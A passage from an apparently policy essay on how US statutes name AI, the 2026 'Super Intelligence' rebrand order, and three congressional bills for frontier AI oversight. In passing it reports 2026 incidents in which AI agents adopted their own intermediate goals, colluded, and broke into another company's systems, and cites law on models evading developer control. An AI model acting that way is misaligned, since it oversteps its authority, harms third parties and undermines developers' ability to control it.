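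To avoid relying on such tests, Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators estimate the resources needed to build a dangerously capable planner and set the limit there. This would probably bring back a threshold on computation, with the same weakness that later training can make a large difference while taking little computation. Still, the proposal identifies the property behind the fear of losing control much more precisely than a law about chatbots or large models would. It is therefore a good guide to what regulators should investigate, but not yet a test that a court could easily apply.

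### The words in the statute

Some consumer advocates think the term "AI" is too broad for laws to use. In *Specific Terms for Specific Risks*, written for EPIC and the Consumer Federation of America, Williams and Winters (2025) say it covers everything from spam filters and licence plate readers to chatbots and software that sets rents. They would call the whole group "automated systems" and have each law name a particular technology, setting or harm. They point out that children's bicycles and airliners are both vehicles, but nobody applies the same rules to them.

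Regulating specific products, as SB 243 does, works well for harms that people already understand, such as fake intimate images or biased CV screening. This approach works less well for a general model, which can act as a companion in one conversation and book a truck in another. Williams and Winters list agents as one kind of generative AI, alongside tools that transcribe speech, although an agent's main risk comes from what it does rather than what it generates. A legislature that regulated only specific products would need a new law for each thing an agent learned to do, so a law about the underlying model is a useful addition.

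Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to some bills' descriptions of tools that "make" important decisions, because this wording can hide the fact that people chose the training data, the objectives and how to use the output. Brookings would keep "decide" for people and institutions, and use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for systems. For example, "AI verifies identity" would become a statement that a named contractor uses a face-matching algorithm, built by a named developer, with a stated error threshold. A buyer can test a system against that description, but would find it hard to test whether it "recognises" someone.

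The advice to name who is responsible is sound for any system. The list of verbs suits software that scores job applicants, but it lacks a good word for an agent that sends a message, runs code or publishes a file. Brookings also writes that AI systems do not choose their objectives. In the 2026 incidents, this was true of the overall task, but not of the intermediate goals that OpenAI's agents adopted. If a statute had no words for that behaviour, a developer could more easily argue that the law did not require the company to prevent it.

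A law can describe an AI model as acting like an agent without excusing the company behind it. SB 53 uses human-sounding language for models, such as "evading the control" of the developer and using "deceptive techniques", but it places every duty on the developer. The experiments on wording also suggest that people still hold developers responsible when they see the AI as a cause of harm. The choice of verb therefore probably matters less than whether the sentence makes clear who must act.

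The Cicero Institute, a policy group that favours lighter regulation, argues in *Chatbots are not AI* that a chatbot is only an interface and that most of AI's value will come from elsewhere. One example is AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures and doesn't converse. Another is Uber Freight, which used machine learning to cut the share of miles its trucks drive empty from about 30% to between 10% and 15%. The institute fears that heavy regulation of chatbots would slow these other technologies, because they share the same methods.

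The chat window is only an interface, but it doesn't follow that chatbots should have fewer rules. A rule that a companion chatbot must remind teenagers to take a break places no burden on AlphaFold. Rules about chat windows also leave the systems behind them largely unregulated, which is at least as good a reason to add rules for models and agents as to have fewer rules for chatbots.

### "Super Intelligence" for everything

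On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their communications. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, Trump had told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes in his online poll went to the new name rather than "superior intelligence".

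Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the technology industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. The order instead applies the word to anything that meets an existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. A spam filter fits that definition, so the order gives it the same name as a frontier model. This exaggerates what the filter can do, whereas "chatbot" may understate what an agent can do by suggesting that it only talks.

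The executive order changed no one's legal duties. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition, with a deadline of 28 November according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). Only Congress can write that definition into statute. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* warns that until Congress does so, organisations have to manage two sets of terms that may refer to the same systems. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Giella found both terms on federal websites in December, including on a State Department page that announced an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then used "AI" four times.

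On the same day as the order, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments with no legal force. Its safety measures are aimed at developers of frontier models rather than at everything the order covers. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments therefore imply that powerful systems can cause trouble inside the company before any customer uses them.

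### Three proposals in Congress

Two weeks before the Accord, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute asked the Senate for binding rules. Their letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), cited the summer's "wave of multi-agent AI incidents". Senator Adam Schiff, referring to the same events in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), wrote of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents".

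*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as of early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They seem to be written for different kinds of AI system.

| Proposal | Distinctive measures | System it seems to assume |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | independent checks, but no binding federal safety standards | a powerful model whose developer will mostly manage the risks if outsiders are watching |
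| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | government approval before release | a powerful model that becomes dangerous when it reaches users |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | government evaluators inside companies, safety standards, liability for a model's unintended actions against others, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | an agent that can do harm even before release, and may help build its successors |

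The SAFE AI Act fits the 2026 incidents best. It would require tests before a company uses a model internally, and would make a developer liable if its agents broke into another company's systems on their own initiative. Schiff wrote about agents, but an approval rule tied to release would not have covered the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI did not plan to release it. None of the three requires deciding whether a model "really" plans. A court applying a liability rule like the one in the SAFE AI Act would have to decide what the model did and whether anyone intended it, which is much easier to establish than what went on inside the network.

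The proposals also leave stronger state laws such as SB 53 in place. This is a large change from an earlier draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, which proposed preempting state laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June. The version they introduced in July still aimed for uniform national rules, and Obernolte said it focused on "the largest developers and most advanced models", as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports. He has not formally joined the revised bill.

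None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, Maloy. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that 11 other AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs.

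Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, though the power to halt a dangerous model in an emergency would apply almost at once. If time horizons kept doubling every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, agents could complete tasks about 18 times as long by the time the rest of the law applied.
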